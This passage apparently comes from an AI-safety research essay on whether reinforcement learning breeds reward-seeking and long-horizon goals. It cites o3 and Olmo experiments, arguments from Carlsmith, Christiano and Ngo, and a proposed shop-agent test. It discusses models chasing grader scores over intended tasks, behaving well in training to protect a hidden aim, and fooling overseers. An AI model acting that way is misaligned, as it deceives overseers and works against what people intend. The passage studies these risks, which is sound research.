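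The general strategy might also be one that the developers don't want. The framework's example is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader will score highly instead of the intended task. This works in every training environment, because every environment has a grader. *Physics of RL* also finds, in a toy model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, roughly according to a power law.

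The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the failed replication whether variety was the cause.

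### Planning further ahead without caring about what happens later

An agent can take distant consequences into account without caring about them for their own sake. Suppose a developer asks the shop agent for a ten-year business plan and scores it within the hour. The agent compares rent over ten years to write a good plan, so its planning horizon is ten years. But it may do this only because a better plan gets a higher score today, and it may not care what happens to the shop afterwards.

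An episode is the period whose consequences can affect the training signal, and Carlsmith explains why training doesn't directly teach a model to care about what happens after it. If an episode lasts a month, training can penalise a model for ignoring the effects of its actions three weeks later, but not five years later, because those later effects can't change the training signal. If the model gives up reward within the month for something later, its score falls. The same reasoning applies to episodes of five minutes or a year.

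One exception is a model that already has an aim for the distant future and behaves well in training to protect that aim. The model loses no reward by having the aim, so training does not select against it.

Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make long-term aims somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, and a long-term aim could use both the habit and the skill. Carlsmith also has what he calls a hazy intuition that such a model is more likely to start optimising for the indefinite future, but he can't clearly justify it. In particular, it isn't obvious that caring about the next five minutes is simpler to learn than caring about the next month.

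Developers may also try to create long-term aims on purpose, because they can't wait a year to score every attempt at raising annual profit. They could instead score short stretches of behaviour by how much each seems to help next year's profit. The model might then learn to care about next year's profit, or only about impressing the people who judge it. Those people may also be unable to tell similar aims apart. For example, they may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to others. Training would then reward an aim that ignores the harm at least as much as one that includes avoiding it.

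Christiano expects short-term goals to carry forward for a different reason. Most of the mechanisms he listed let a system plan further ahead without changing its goal. If the shop agent plans a year ahead by repeating its one-day forecast of cash, it still pursues cash. The same would be true if it grouped weeks into months or reasoned through more steps.

This worried Christiano because developers can train most easily on goals they can measure quickly. If the shop agent's hourly score ignores whether customers are treated fairly, planning over a year won't correct that. The agent would only become better at earning cash at customers' expense. Christiano was not certain that AI systems would pursue the goals used in training, and thought they might end up with unrelated values or a mixture. He also pointed out that an agent that aims to do well in its evaluations might find, once in use,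 that nobody is evaluating it any more. It would then be unclear what the agent should aim for.

Ngo was more hopeful that agents would learn to do what people intend. During training, an agent sees the instructions but usually not the reward, so its aims may form around the instructions. Ngo conceded that an agent that tries only to look obedient will get more reward whenever it can fool its overseers, but expected agents to be bad at fooling them for most of their training.

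An experiment could test separately whether the shop agent can predict long-term effects and whether it acts on those predictions. After training it on one-hour tasks scored by cash, researchers would ask it how a cheap bulk order would affect the shop in January. They would then offer it the same order during an ordinary hour, without mentioning January, with a discount that raises the current score and a bill that arrives in January. If the agent predicts a cash shortage when asked but still places the order, it can foresee the shortage but doesn't act on it. If it declines the order, it may have extended its goal beyond the hour. Researchers would still have to rule out that it was repeating a shopkeeping rule from pretraining, for instance by running the test again in an invented business where the usual advice is wrong.
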